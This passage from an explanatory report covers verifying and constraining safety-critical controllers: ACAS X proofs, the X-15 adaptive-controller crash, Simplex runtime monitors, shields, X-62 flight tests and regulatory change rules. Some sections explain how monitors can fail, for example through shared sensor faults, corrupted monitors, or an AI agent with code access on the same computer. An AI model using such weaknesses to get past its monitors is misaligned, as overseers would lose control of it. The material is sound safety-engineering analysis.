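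They also examined encounters in which both aircraft carried ACAS X and coordinated their advice. In 29,295 of 589,560 situations, the advice was not provably safe even though better advice existed. The team simulated these situations with the full system, where later advice could correct earlier mistakes, and 3,301 still ended in near-collisions.

In all 3,301 cases, the aircraft were closing slowly, at between 10 and 200 feet per second. At 100 feet per second, one aircraft can take 10 seconds to cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone around the other, so the two have to stay apart vertically for all of that time. The designers had made a wrong assumption about how long aircraft could stay close together horizontally, and they were working on a correction at the time of the report.

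The fault lay in the model, as with the worn valve in the care home, so a more thorough search would not have fixed it. The checkers found it because they used a different model. The earlier *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (von Essen and Giannakopoulou, 2014) instead used a decision process based on the ACAS X design, so it shared many of that design's assumptions. A release gate that reuses the designers' model can find mistakes in the computation but is likely to miss mistakes in the model.

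Proofs also depend on assumptions about the other pilot. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2022) modelled the encounter as a two-player game in which the other aircraft can change course. They proved that, under certain conditions, there is always a manoeuvre that avoids a collision, but this does not prove that the table recommends it. They had to limit how sharply the other aircraft could manoeuvre, since nobody can guarantee escape from a more agile aircraft.

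### Replacing the table with neural networks

The tables are large for certified aircraft computers, especially the tables for ACAS Xu. Its table of turns originally needed hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers made it 180 times smaller by removing points in areas where the scores changed smoothly, but it still needed more than 2 gigabytes.

In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2016), Julian, Lopez and colleagues trained a neural network to reproduce this smaller table, which covered 120 million states and five actions. The network had about 600,000 parameters and took up a thousandth of the table's space. In 1.5 million simulated encounters, it did slightly better than the table on their measures, apparently because it smoothed out the jumps between stored points.

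The training had to preserve the ranking of the actions as well as their scores. Two actions often have almost equal scores, so a small error can put the second-best action first. Ordinary training, which penalises all errors of the same size equally, kept only 72–74% of the table's turning advice. Julian and colleagues added a heavier penalty for errors that could change which action ranked first, which raised the figure to 90–94%.

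A network is harder to check than a table because it has no list of entries to go through. Julian and Kochenderfer addressed this problem in 2019 for VerticalCAS, after replacing its 1.22-gigabyte table with nine networks totalling 103 kilobytes. The networks gave the same advice as the table 94.9% of the time. The differing advice might be just as safe, so the researchers checked for near-collisions directly.

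The researchers divided the possible situations into 653,600 small cells. For each cell, a verification program found all the advice the networks could give anywhere inside it. They then calculated every cell the aircraft could reach one second later, and repeated this until a near-collision became possible or the set of reachable cells stopped changing. The method covers every situation within its assumptions, including those between the table's points.

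VerticalCAS passed when the other aircraft flew level and the pilot responded at once. It still passed when the pilot's acceleration differed from the expected value by up to 5 feet per second squared, but failed at 6. HorizontalCAS, a companion system that advises turns, was less robust. It passed when both aircraft turned at exactly the expected rates, but failed when the researchers allowed slight deviations. They then lowered the penalty for alerts and trained new networks, which alerted more often and tolerated deviations of 0.2 degrees per second.

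The method treats every cell as if any advice possible within it could occur at any point in it, so it may find collisions that could never happen. A failure therefore does not prove that a system is dangerous. A pass is much stronger evidence, but it applies only to these simplified systems, not to the real ACAS X.

### Pilots who do not respond as expected

Pilot behavior is among the hardest things to model. ACAS X's designers assumed that a pilot would start to follow new advice within five seconds, or within three if the system strengthened earlier advice. VerticalCAS's designers assumed an immediate response. When Julian and Kochenderfer allowed for pilot delays of up to three seconds, near-collisions became possible.

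The cause was a loop between the pilot and the system. Suppose the other aircraft is slightly higher and the system advises a descent. The pilot is still following earlier advice to climb, and rises past the other aircraft. The other aircraft is now below, so the system advises a climb, just as the pilot begins to descend. Each change of advice makes sense at that moment, but the pilot is always following earlier advice. Julian and Kochenderfer solved the problem by preventing the system from reversing its advice more than once.

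Even without such a loop, a wrong pilot model can make the calculated risk far too low. In the three-step example above, the best policy waits and then alerts twice, so the chance of a near-collision is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.5%. If alerts actually work 60% of the time instead of 90%, the chance with the same table is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 8%, which is 16 times higher.

Pilots who ignore the advice have a similar effect on the risk ratio. If a tenth of pilots ignored the system in the earlier example, 10 of the 100 near-collisions would happen as before. Those who followed it would still have, on average, 4.5 unresolved near-collisions and 0.9 new ones, so the risk ratio would rise from 0.06 to 0.154. Pilots may have good reasons not to follow the system. Jeannin and colleagues attribute the 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, to conflicting orders from TCAS and air traffic control.

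### Certification and use

Kochenderfer and colleagues expected certification to depend on how engineers used the computed logic. If engineers only used it for ideas while writing their own rules, certification would hardly change. If the aircraft used the logic directly, simulations and flight tests would remain central, but engineers might not be able to understand the logic by reading it. The safety community would need confidence in the method that produced it.

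This partly answers Flint's worry about products of search that nobody can explain. People can't explain 38 million table entries one by one, but they can examine the model, the cost function and the algorithm, and test the finished table against independent proofs. Julian and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that significant certification concerns remained for neural networks.

The FAA planned for ACAS Xa to enter service around 2020, and Julian and Kochenderfer reported that it had become an international standard by 2019. Other versions of ACAS X were still in development, although ACAS Xu had flown on NASA's uncrewed Ikhana aircraft in 2014. We cannot tell from the standard how many airliners carry the system. The evidence above comes from simulations, proofs and tests, so it does not establish how well ACAS X works in everyday service.

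### Why the method suits this task

Collision avoidance is an unusually good task to compute in advance. An encounter lasts less than a minute, the system has fewer than 20 options, and engineers can define failure in feet and have plenty of data on how aircraft move. The faults that the checkers found came from the model and the costs, not from a hidden inner optimiser. For a task like this, separating design search from runtime control gave people time to find billions of questionable entries and correct some of their causes before passengers depended on the system.

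To cover a second aircraft, the VerticalCAS table would need to include its height, vertical speed and time to horizontal conflict, which would increase the number of states from 36 million to about 3.8 trillion. ACAS X avoids this by calculating scores for each aircraft separately and combining them in flight. Because the combined advice is not computed before flight, checking the table alone does not cover it.

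## Controllers that adjusted themselves in flight

The ACAS X table does not change during flight. In the 1960s, NASA and the US Air Force tried the opposite approach on the X-15, a rocket plane that flew at up to 6.7 times the speed of sound and as high as 354,200 feet. One of the three X-15s carried the MH-96, a controller that adjusted its own gain throughout each flight. That aircraft crashed in 1967, killing its pilot. The other two had conventional controllers with fixed gains, so the programme allows a rough comparison.

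### The MH-96 rule

The X-15's gain was the number of degrees the controller moved a control surface for each degree per second of unwanted rotation. Control surfaces push against the air, and the pressure of the oncoming air ranged from almost zero at high altitude to 1,889 pounds per square foot. A fixed gain would therefore either do very little in thin air or overcorrect in thick air.

Overcorrection makes a system swing back and forth, as the overpowered heating unit did, and the swings can grow from a tiny error. Suppose a controller commands 1.5 degrees of cooling per degree of error, up to one degree, and the unit delivers twice the commanded amount. An error of 0.1 degrees becomes −0.2, then 0.4, −0.8 and 1.2. The unit is then at full power, so the swings stop growing, but the room keeps alternating between 1.2 degrees too warm and 0.8 too cold. Engineers call this self-sustaining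 oscillation of constant size a limit cycle.

The MH-96, built by Minneapolis-Honeywell, used a very small limit cycle to find the right gain. It raised the gain as long as the actuators that moved the control surfaces were steady. A filter picked out oscillations near the actuators' natural frequency, and when these passed a preset size, a motor turned the gain down. This was supposed to keep the gain close to the critical value at which the system becomes unstable. Under the old tuning rule for heating controllers, an engineer also raises the gain until the output oscillates, but only once, before the system goes into service.

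The method did not need an accurate model of the aircraft. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes simulator tests in which engineers changed the aerodynamics so much that a pilot could not fly the aircraft unaided. With the MH-96, the aircraft still handled acceptably.

### What the pilots thought

In 65 flights, the MH-96 had only two lasting failures that affected its performance. Pilots rated it about the same as the fixed-gain controllers in thick air and better in thin air. The difference was clearest when the aircraft re-entered the atmosphere, because the MH-96's high gain damped out most oscillations before the air pressure rose. One pilot called the adaptive aircraft "vastly superior" during re-entry and the unpowered flight above the atmosphere.

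But the adaptive aircraft had other advantages. The MH-96 could hold the aircraft's attitude automatically. It also let the pilot use one stick for both the control surfaces and the small rockets that turned the aircraft where the air was too thin for the surfaces to work. Thompson and Welsh pointed out in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems* that engineers could give a fixed-gain controller automatic hold modes too. They doubted that aircraft needed adaptive control, since a controller could switch between several preset gains if one was not enough.

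The gain was also away from its critical value most of the time, and pilots usually did not notice. This suggests that much of the MH-96's continual adjustment made little practical difference.

### When the rule adjusted the gain the wrong way

The rule treated oscillation as a sign that the gain was too high. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's movements could contain frequencies that passed through the filter, so the MH-96 sometimes lowered the gain when it should not have. Large, slow signals saturated the electronics and hid the oscillation, so the gain rose past its critical value.

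On two flights before the accident, the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll. The X-15 used the same tail surfaces for pitch and roll, and pitch control had taken up all their available movement.

Limit cycles also occurred in aircraft without adaptive control. Tremant (1962), in *Operational Experiences and Characteristics of the X-15 Flight Control System*, reported one, mainly in roll, when an X-15 with the ordinary controller flew at high air pressure. But a fixed gain does not depend on whether a filter has detected the oscillation.

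### The flight of 15 November 1967

Major Michael Adams was flying the adaptive X-15 to about 250,000 feet. A minute after a B-52 released the plane, the motor of a wingtip experiment began to arc in the thin air. The resulting electrical noise lasted almost three minutes and kept lowering the MH-96's gain.

This alone would not have mattered much, because the aircraft handled acceptably even at minimum gain. But the designers had also used the gain to switch the small rockets on and off. They came on when the average gain passed 90% of its maximum, a sign that the air was thin, and went off when it fell below 60%. The noise therefore kept them off for most of the flight above the atmosphere, and Adams had no light or instrument showing that they were off. Engineers had found a similar fault on the simulator, where a sharp movement of the stick could switch the rockets off. They had fixed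 that problem, but electrical noise could still switch the rockets off.

The aircraft had meanwhile begun to drift to the right. About three minutes after release, Adams switched to a separate stick that operated the rockets directly. He apparently misread his main attitude display, which had two modes, and turned the aircraft further off course. It was soon travelling sideways and entered a spin at about Mach 5.

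During the spin, large signals hid the oscillation and the gain rose to its maximum. The aircraft came out of the spin at about 120,000 feet and fell into thicker air, where the gain needed to come down. Instead, a limit cycle began in pitch. The tail surfaces swung back and forth through 20 degrees at their top speed of 26 degrees per second, leaving Adams with no effective control in pitch or roll. The aircraft broke up about 17 seconds after the oscillation started.

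The MH-96 had a maximum gain, but that limit was safe only in thin air, so it did not prevent the crash. A useful limit would have needed to fall as the aircraft descended, but the designers had chosen the MH-96 partly to avoid measuring the air.

### Explaining the crash

The accident board considered whether Adams had become disoriented. It recommended testing future X-15 pilots for sensitivity to vertigo and giving ground controllers a display of the aircraft's heading, according to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*.

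Thompson and Welsh wrote in 1970 that adaptation could not be solely blamed for the crash, but could not be absolved either. Faster actuators, or separate surfaces for pitch and roll, would have prevented this failure, but the MH-96 was supposed to work despite such limitations. They concluded that it had functioned as designed, but that the design had not allowed for this combination of events.

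The NASA Engineering and Safety Center re-examined the accident almost 50 years later. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, put more of the responsibility on the organisation. Managers had not required tests of the experiment's motor in high-altitude conditions. The aircraft's design and the ground controllers failed to warn Adams, who heard that he was in "real good shape" 36 seconds before he reported the spin. Barshi and colleagues thought he would very likely have survived if the controllers had abandoned the mission when the first faults appeared.

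They found no evidence that disorientation had affected Adams during the climb or the planned experiments. In their account, his mistakes were leaving the drift uncorrected and forgetting to turn off the MH-96 when he changed sticks. Turning it off would probably have prevented the final oscillation, which they blamed for destroying the aircraft. They held that the electrical fault started the accident, that the MH-96 made it worse by switching off the rockets, and that its excessive gain then broke up the aircraft after it had come out of its spin.

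Orr also thought that engineers could have predicted the limit cycle with a mathematical method available at the time. He told NASA (2015) that designers who relied only on simulation might have missed it. Engineers can therefore learn about such a failure before flight by analysing the adjustment rule, without having to freeze the gain.

In 2008, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the flight in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* and blamed the interaction between the electrical fault and the MH-96. They represented the fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface. The simulated aircraft drifted, left its planned path and spun, and the controller's gain entered a limit cycle. The simulation did not reproduce Adams's excessive wing-rocking manoeuvre or his recovery from the spin.

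The simulation assumed the 80% loss. In Thompson and Welsh's account, the noise lowered the gain and switched off the rockets, which is a different fault. The simulation also replaced the pilot with a simple automatic controller, so it could not test whether he misread his display. It shows one way the MH-96 could lose control, but not that this happened on the real flight.

### What one accident can show

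The X-15 programme had one fatal accident in 199 flights, 65 of them by the adaptive aircraft. If both kinds of controller had been equally dangerous per flight, the accident would still have had about a one-in-three chance of happening to the adaptive aircraft. That aircraft also had different displays, and on its last flight it carried a faulty experiment to high altitude. The accident is therefore almost no evidence of whether adaptive controllers fail more often than fixed ones. There are no other cases to add. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call it the first and only aerospace flight accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight controller.

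The accident does show that a controller can work well for dozens of flights and then adjust itself in a dangerous direction when its measurements no longer mean what its designers expected.

### A stability proof that depended on the model

The MH-96 had no mathematical proof of stability. By around 1980, control theorists had proved that several newer adaptive controllers were stable. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1985), by Charles Rohrs, Lena Valavani, Michael Athans and Gunter Stein, showed that these controllers could still become unstable when the real system had dynamics missing from the model.

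In their main example, the designer's model is a simple system whose output y responds to an input u:

dy/dt = −y + 2u.

The real system also has a much faster component that the model omits. This component delays slow signals by about 0.13 seconds, which seems harmless in a system that takes a second or more to respond.

The controller is supposed to make the system respond three times as fast. A feedback gain of 1 does this, since u = −y turns the equation into dy/dt = −3y. A gain above about 17 makes the real system's output oscillate more and more widely, but in the designer's model every gain above 1 is stable, so the adaptive rule appears able to raise the gain without risk.

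A simplified case shows how the gain can get there. If the target is zero, the usual adaptive rule changes the gain k according to

dk/dt = γy²,

where γ sets the speed of adaptation. A square is never negative, so k can only rise. Suppose a small disturbance keeps y oscillating between −0.1 and 0.1. The average of y² is 0.005, and with γ = 1 the gain takes 3,200 seconds to climb from 1 to 17. The system may look normal for most of an hour before it goes out of control. Rohrs and his co-authors found this kind of slow drift in simulation, and also showed that certain oscillating commands could cause instability without any disturbance.

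A fixed gain of 1 would have been safe here, even though it came from the same incomplete model, because it would have stayed far below 17. But a designer could get the same protection with a variable gain capped at 5. Another remedy is a leak, which keeps pulling the gain back towards its original value. If the leak removes 1% of the excess over that value every second, the gain in this example stops rising at 1.5.

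Both remedies still need some knowledge of the real system. If the omitted component were slow enough to cause instability at a gain of 4, a cap of 5 would not be safe.

### A redesigned controller for the X-15

Dydek and colleagues applied later theory to the X-15. They calculated fixed gains for ten combinations of speed and altitude along the planned flight, then added an adaptive correction with an upper bound on its parameters. When a control surface reached its limit, their controller, unlike the MH-96, estimated how much of the error this had caused and did not adapt to that part.

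In the simulation with the damaged tail surface, the new controller kept the aircraft close to its planned path, although some control surfaces spent long periods at or near their limits. It performed about as well as it did without the damage.

Dydek and colleagues simulated one flight path with one assumed fault, which cannot support their conclusion that a modern controller would have completed all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights safely. They attributed the improvement partly to better fixed gains and more measurements, but reported no test of the fixed gains alone. The result shows that bounded adaptation can work in a case where the MH-96 failed, but not how much of the recovery came from adaptation. Their later article, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), is more cautious about the cause of the crash and examines how events "might have led" to it.

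### Limited adaptation on the Space Launch System

NASA now uses a narrower form of adaptation on the Space Launch System, the rocket for its Artemis Moon missions. Most of the rocket's controller follows a schedule of gains that engineers set before launch. *Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control* (VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues, 2023) describes an added element that multiplies the controller's command by a number k. In the early design, k stayed between 0.5 and 2, so the element could at most halve or double the command.

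The version that flew calculates

1 + (tracking error term) − (oscillation term),

applies the limits, and smooths the result to get k. If the rocket responds too slowly, the first term might be 0.4. If there is also some rapid oscillation, the second might be 0.1, and k moves towards 1.3. With terms of 1.6 and 0.1, the sum would be 2.5, and the early limits would cut it to 2. When both terms fall to zero, k returns to 1.

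The oscillation term came partly from the X-15, but the new design does not keep raising the gain in search of instability. During a normal launch it should hardly adapt. Engineers chose the early limits to match a standard safety margin, which requires a controller to remain stable if its gain halves or doubles. Electrical noise like that on Adams's flight could still move k in the wrong direction, but only to its lower limit.

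Even these limits do not guarantee stability. A rocket that has left its expected conditions may already have used up its safety margin, so doubling the gain could make it unstable. A changing gain can also cause instability even when every constant gain in the range would be safe. VanZwieten and colleagues acknowledge that the usual stability tests are not enough for the adaptive element, and NASA carried out a separate analysis. The designers also changed the smoothing filter, partly to stop k from oscillating between its limits.

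NASA accepted this extra work because fixed controllers have lost rockets too. In 1995, a Conestoga rocket went out of control after engineers misjudged the frequency at which it would bend. The first Delta III failed in 1998 when a modelling error led to excessive roll commands that used up its hydraulic fluid. Neither controller could correct for its designers' mistake in flight. VanZwieten and colleagues think a similar adaptive element might have prevented both losses, though nobody can test this.

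NASA tested the element in 2013 on an F/A-18 jet that imitated the rocket's slow response. The jet flew more than 100 simulated launch paths, and in some tests the element suppressed an unstable vibration in the jet's structure. The element first flew on the rocket during the uncrewed Artemis I launch on 16 November 2022. VanZwieten and colleagues report that it worked as intended and that the flight stayed within expectations, which is evidence that it did no harm on a normal launch. Because Artemis I did not need the element to correct a failure, the evidence that it could save a failing rocket still comes from simulations and the F/A-18 tests.

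## Runtime monitors and certification rules

NASA limited how far its rocket's adaptive element could change a command, whatever the rocket was doing. A fixed limit like this is often too crude for a component that searches or learns, because a command such as full speed can be harmless on an empty road and fatal in front of a wall. Engineers therefore also use runtime monitors, which let a component that nobody can verify control the system as long as something simpler could still bring it to safety.

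### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described the standard design, Simplex, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). It pairs an advanced controller that performs well but has no proof of safety with a simple controller that performs less well but that engineers have verified. A monitor selects which one controls the system. Crenshaw (2008), who wrote her dissertation under Sha, described the aim as keeping the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the original purpose was to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update controllers while those systems were running.

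*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) introduced the idea with a safeguard that would also work for Flint's sorting network. A slow, verified program takes over if a fast, unverified one fails a simple check or runs out of time. The output is always correct, even if a person takes the place of the fast program.

Control is harder because often nothing can test whether a command is right. In Simplex, the monitor only has to check whether the simple controller could still handle the state that the command would produce. If it could, the monitor allows the command, even a poor one.

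### A vehicle approaching a wall

Suppose a driverless truck is travelling towards a wall at 20 metres per second, and its simple controller only brakes, at 5 metres per second squared. A vehicle travelling at speed v with deceleration b stops in a distance of v²/(2b), so the truck needs 400/10, or 40 metres.

The monitor checks the truck ten times a second, and the brakes take 0.4 seconds to engage. If the monitor leaves the advanced controller in charge, it can't order braking until the next check 0.1 seconds later, so the truck may travel for another half-second before it starts to slow. At a steady speed, it would cover 10 metres in that time. But the advanced controller might accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared. The truck would then cover 10.25 metres in that half-second, reach 21 metres per second and need another 44.1 metres to stop.

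With t for the delay and a for the greatest acceleration, the monitor leaves the advanced controller in charge only while

distance to the wall > vt + ½at² + (v + at)²/2b.

At 20 metres per second the limit is 54.35 metres, and at 10 it is 17.35.

As with the care home's proof, the protection against hitting the wall does not depend on how the advanced controller chooses its commands. Even an inner optimiser with the wrong objective could not drive the truck into the wall. It could still take the cargo to the wrong city or hit a pedestrian, because the monitor only measures the distance to the wall.

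The guarantee also depends on accurate numbers. If rain halves the truck's braking deceleration to 2.5 metres per second squared and the monitor still uses 5, it takes over at about 54 metres and the truck hits the wall at about 13 metres per second. The worn valve in the care home caused the same kind of error.

The engineers could set the monitor's limit for a wet road at all times, which moves it out to 98.45 metres. On a dry road, an advanced controller could safely delay full braking until 50 metres, so the monitor would take over about 48 metres too early. Engineers call such switching conservative, and it means the truck gets less use out of the advanced controller.

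The monitor also needs a rule for returning control to the advanced controller. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), it does this once the system is safe and stable. If the monitor returned control as soon as the truck was back within the limit, the advanced controller could immediately speed up and trigger the brakes again, repeating the cycle until the truck reached the wall. Setting a stricter limit for returning control than for taking it prevents most of this switching.

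### What the backup needs

Sha's example of a system in service is the Boeing 777. Its normal controller is complex and gives optimised control over a wide range of conditions. Its secondary controller uses control laws that Boeing developed for the 747, which had by then been in use for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

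According to Sha, engineers must verify that faults in the complex component cannot corrupt the monitor or the simple controller. They must also verify that the simple parts run on time and work correctly despite every fault the designers have assumed could happen. Protecting the monitor is easy if the advanced controller is a neural network that only outputs a steering angle and a speed, but much harder if it is an AI agent that can write and run programs on the same computer.

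The arrangement can also fail if the monitor and the advanced controller share a weakness. If both rely on one camera in the truck, and the camera fails to pick out a white wall in fog, neither will brake. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that extra copies of a component give little protection against design faults they all share, and that such faults are common in components that learn. Simplex uses different algorithms or sensors to reduce this risk.

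Some newer versions are designed to reduce unnecessary takeovers by the safe controller. *Synergistic Simplex* describes an earlier system, Neural Simplex, in which the safe controller passes limited information to the complex one for this purpose. The paper extends this cooperation to the software that detects objects. More communication may reduce false alarms, but it also gives engineers more connections to check for the faults on Sha's list.

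### Shielding

A shield checks each action of a reinforcement learning agent against a formal specification before the agent takes it, and blocks or replaces any action that would violate the specification. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes shields as enforcing constraints written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events that uses terms such as "always" and "until".

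A toy version of the truck shows how engineers build one. The vehicle moves along a row of squares. At each step it can raise its speed by one, keep it, or lower it by one, and then moves forward by its new speed. The specification is that it never hits the wall.

Before training starts, a program marks every state in which the vehicle has hit the wall. It then marks every state from which all three actions lead to a marked state, and repeats this until it finds no more. The unmarked states turn out to be those with at least s(s − 1)/2 free squares ahead, where s is the current speed. With a speed of 3 and five free squares, the shield gives these results:

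| Action | New speed | Free squares left | Free squares needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up | 4 | 1 | 6 | Blocked |
| Keep speed | 3 | 2 | 3 | Blocked |
| Slow down | 2 | 3 | 1 | Allowed |

Keeping the same speed would not cause a crash on this move or the next. But even if the vehicle braked from then on, it would hit the wall on the third move.

A specification can also depend on past events. If the vehicle has to stay still after an emergency stop until a person resets it, the shield has to keep track of whether a reset is pending. This doubles the number of states to consider.

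A design search produces the shield before operation begins, as it does the ACAS X table. The agent behind the shield can keep learning during operation, but it may never learn to brake for itself because the shield always does it. Removing the shield could therefore be dangerous, even after a year without crashes.

Larger systems have too many states to mark one by one, so engineers may use a neural network to score how safe each state is. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) points out that a shield that uses such a network gives no guarantee unless the network is formally verified, and proposes verifying it during operation.

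### Trials in the air

The truck's monitor has one limit and one safe action. A spacecraft inspecting another spacecraft has many limits, and moving away from one limit may bring it closer to another. *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) found switching between two controllers extremely difficult in this setting and used a filter instead. The filter adjusts each command gradually as the spacecraft approaches a limit. In a 2,000-second simulation, a conventional controller was set up to push the spacecraft towards its limits, and the filter kept it within all of them.

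The filter computes the best permitted command at each step, so it does a little optimisation at runtime. This optimisation is much easier to check than a search inside a trained network because engineers choose the constraints and can analyse the method.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports a week of flight tests of a similar method on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test new control systems. The method uses a control barrier function, a formula whose value is positive while the aircraft is within its limits and zero at the edge, and restricts how quickly that value can fall. For example, it might limit an aircraft's descent each second to a tenth of its height above a minimum altitude. The aircraft could then descend at up to 100 feet per second when it is 1,000 feet above the minimum, but at no more than 10 feet per second when it is 100 feet above.

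In the tests, the filter blended the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller, adjusting how hard the aircraft pulled and how fast it rolled. It completed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to push past the limits.

The aircraft can fly under the control of an AI system, but a human pilot flew these tests. A person is a reasonable stand-in for an unpredictable controller, and Sha counts people among the components that nobody can verify. But a pilot cannot try millions of manoeuvres to find one that the filter handles badly, as a training process might. There were also only 14 tests, all successful. Even if they had been independent random trials, a true failure rate of up to about 19% would still have been compatible with that result.

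The X-62 also has a safety system from the 1990s that monitors more than 200 limits. The Air Current, an aviation news service, reports that the system's core stayed the same after a 2022 upgrade that let the Air Force install machine learning models. The Air Force could therefore change the models while relying on a safety system it already trusted.

Thomas (2024) describes a similar arrangement for learned agents on an uncrewed aircraft. The aircraft clips the agent's commands to a permitted range and disables the agent if speed or altitude goes past a limit. The agent's own software contains a second copy of this cut-off, and a remote pilot can disable the agent at any time. Because the cut-off acts only after the aircraft crosses a limit, engineers have to set the limits far enough from danger to leave room for recovery.

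All these systems depend on equations of motion that predict which states are recoverable. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* applies the idea to AI agents that propose changes to cloud computing systems, where no such equations exist. Its gate can reliably stop any change that has not gone through the required checks. But the checks can give only probabilistic assurance that a change will behave as described, and they can be wrong.

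### What regulators allow to change

A monitor limits what a changing component can do. Regulators also have to decide how much the component may change before it needs approval again. Their rules show what they judged prudent, but not how many accidents the rules have prevented.

The EU AI Act places its main requirements on high-risk systems, which include some biometric systems and AI safety components in regulated products. *Article 43* requires a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets those requirements, and a new assessment after any "substantial modification". A system that continues to learn in use can change without a new assessment if the provider determined the changes in advance and documented them for the initial assessment. *Recital 128* lists a new operating system, software architecture or purpose as examples of changes that should lead to a new assessment.

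Providers themselves carry out the assessment for most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists separately from regulated products, so the company that wants to release a system also operates the release gate.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force in July 2026. It amended another part of Article 43 but left the rule on learning unchanged. It also postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market on those dates must comply only if their designs change significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Until then, a provider can avoid the new requirements by keeping an old design, even if a better one exists.

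The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles medical software similarly. A manufacturer can include a "predetermined change control plan" in its application to market a device, and the agency authorises the planned changes as part of that application (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans*, 2024). The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (reissued August 2025), lets the manufacturer make each covered change without a new application. Some other modifications still need one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

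For example, a plan for a program that finds lung tumours might allow the manufacturer to retrain it on images from new scanners, as long as it still finds at least 95% of the tumours in a fixed test set. The plan would not cover using the program to diagnose heart disease.

The EU and the FDA both let developers get approval for a procedure for changing a system, instead of for each version. This is practical, but it only works if the procedure suits the conditions the system will meet. Specifying the procedure in advance does not guarantee this, as shown by the X-15's adaptive controller, whose designers had specified exactly how it would adjust its gain.

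### Aviation's unfinished rules

Traditional aviation certification traces each requirement to the lines of code that implement it. A trained neural network has no such lines, so aviation authorities are developing separate rules for machine learning.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers AI that assists people and AI that works alongside them, including systems trained by supervised and unsupervised learning. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this framework to particular areas of aviation. The Digital Omnibus keeps aviation under its own legislation, which must take the AI Act's requirements into account.

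In a 2026 account of its approach, EASA asks for evidence that a system works safely within its declared operational domain, the conditions it is intended for. It also asks for performance monitoring and configuration control, which means tracking exactly which version is in use and managing every change to it. These requirements suit a frozen model well, whereas a model that changed during every flight would have no single version for the evidence to cover. A retrained model would be a new configuration and would need its own evidence, and so would an old model used outside its domain.

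The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard for developing and certifying aircraft systems that use machine learning. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. That month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation at a Federal Aviation Administration meeting, gave a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists a separate report, targeted for June 2027, on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning. Agreed rules for controllers trained by trial and error may therefore take longer, even if the controllers' parameters never change after release.

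In the United States, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* reports on research that ran from 2021 to 2024. It describes great potential for machine learning in flight control and collision avoidance, but also uncertainty about how to certify it with confidence. The research assessed several methods, including runtime assurance. It could inform a rule but does not itself establish which changes need approval.

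### Old models and bad updates

Freezing a model makes it possible to inspect, but the conditions it works in keep changing. Suppose a medical program reads 1,000 scans a month and is wrong on 5% of them when new. As hospitals replace their scanners, the error rate rises steadily by half a percentage point a month, and each update returns it to 5%. With one update a year, the average rate is 8%, or 960 errors a year. With monthly updates, the average is 5.25%, or 630 errors a year, which is 330 fewer.

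More updates also mean more chances to release a bad one. If a bad update causes 250 extra errors before anyone notices, the 11 additional updates cancel out the benefit once each has a 12% chance of being bad. Monthly updates are better if the chance is lower. These numbers are invented, but a regulator choosing between the two schedules needs real estimates of how quickly the old model gets worse, how often a bad update passes the checks, and how much harm a bad update does before somebody withdraws it.

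A runtime monitor can make frequent updates safer. The truck's owner could install a new planner every night without repeating the proof about the wall, because the proof depends only on the monitor, the brakes and the acceleration limits. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) makes the learned controller's authority conditional on the monitor in this way, and notes that the backup does not have to be as capable as the learned controller.

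However, a runtime monitor needs a simple, safe action to fall back on. A truck can stop and an aircraft can level off, but a program that reads scans has no equivalent. If the program misses a tumour, a monitor would have to find the tumour itself to detect the error. Sending every scan to a doctor would be safe, but it would remove most of the reason for using the program.

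## Experiments on search inside trained networks

Freezing a network's parameters makes the network easier to approve, but the parameters might encode either a large set of rules or a procedure that searches afresh for each input. Hubinger and colleagues expected search when tasks are varied enough. Researchers have examined the internals of several game-playing networks to find out which they use.

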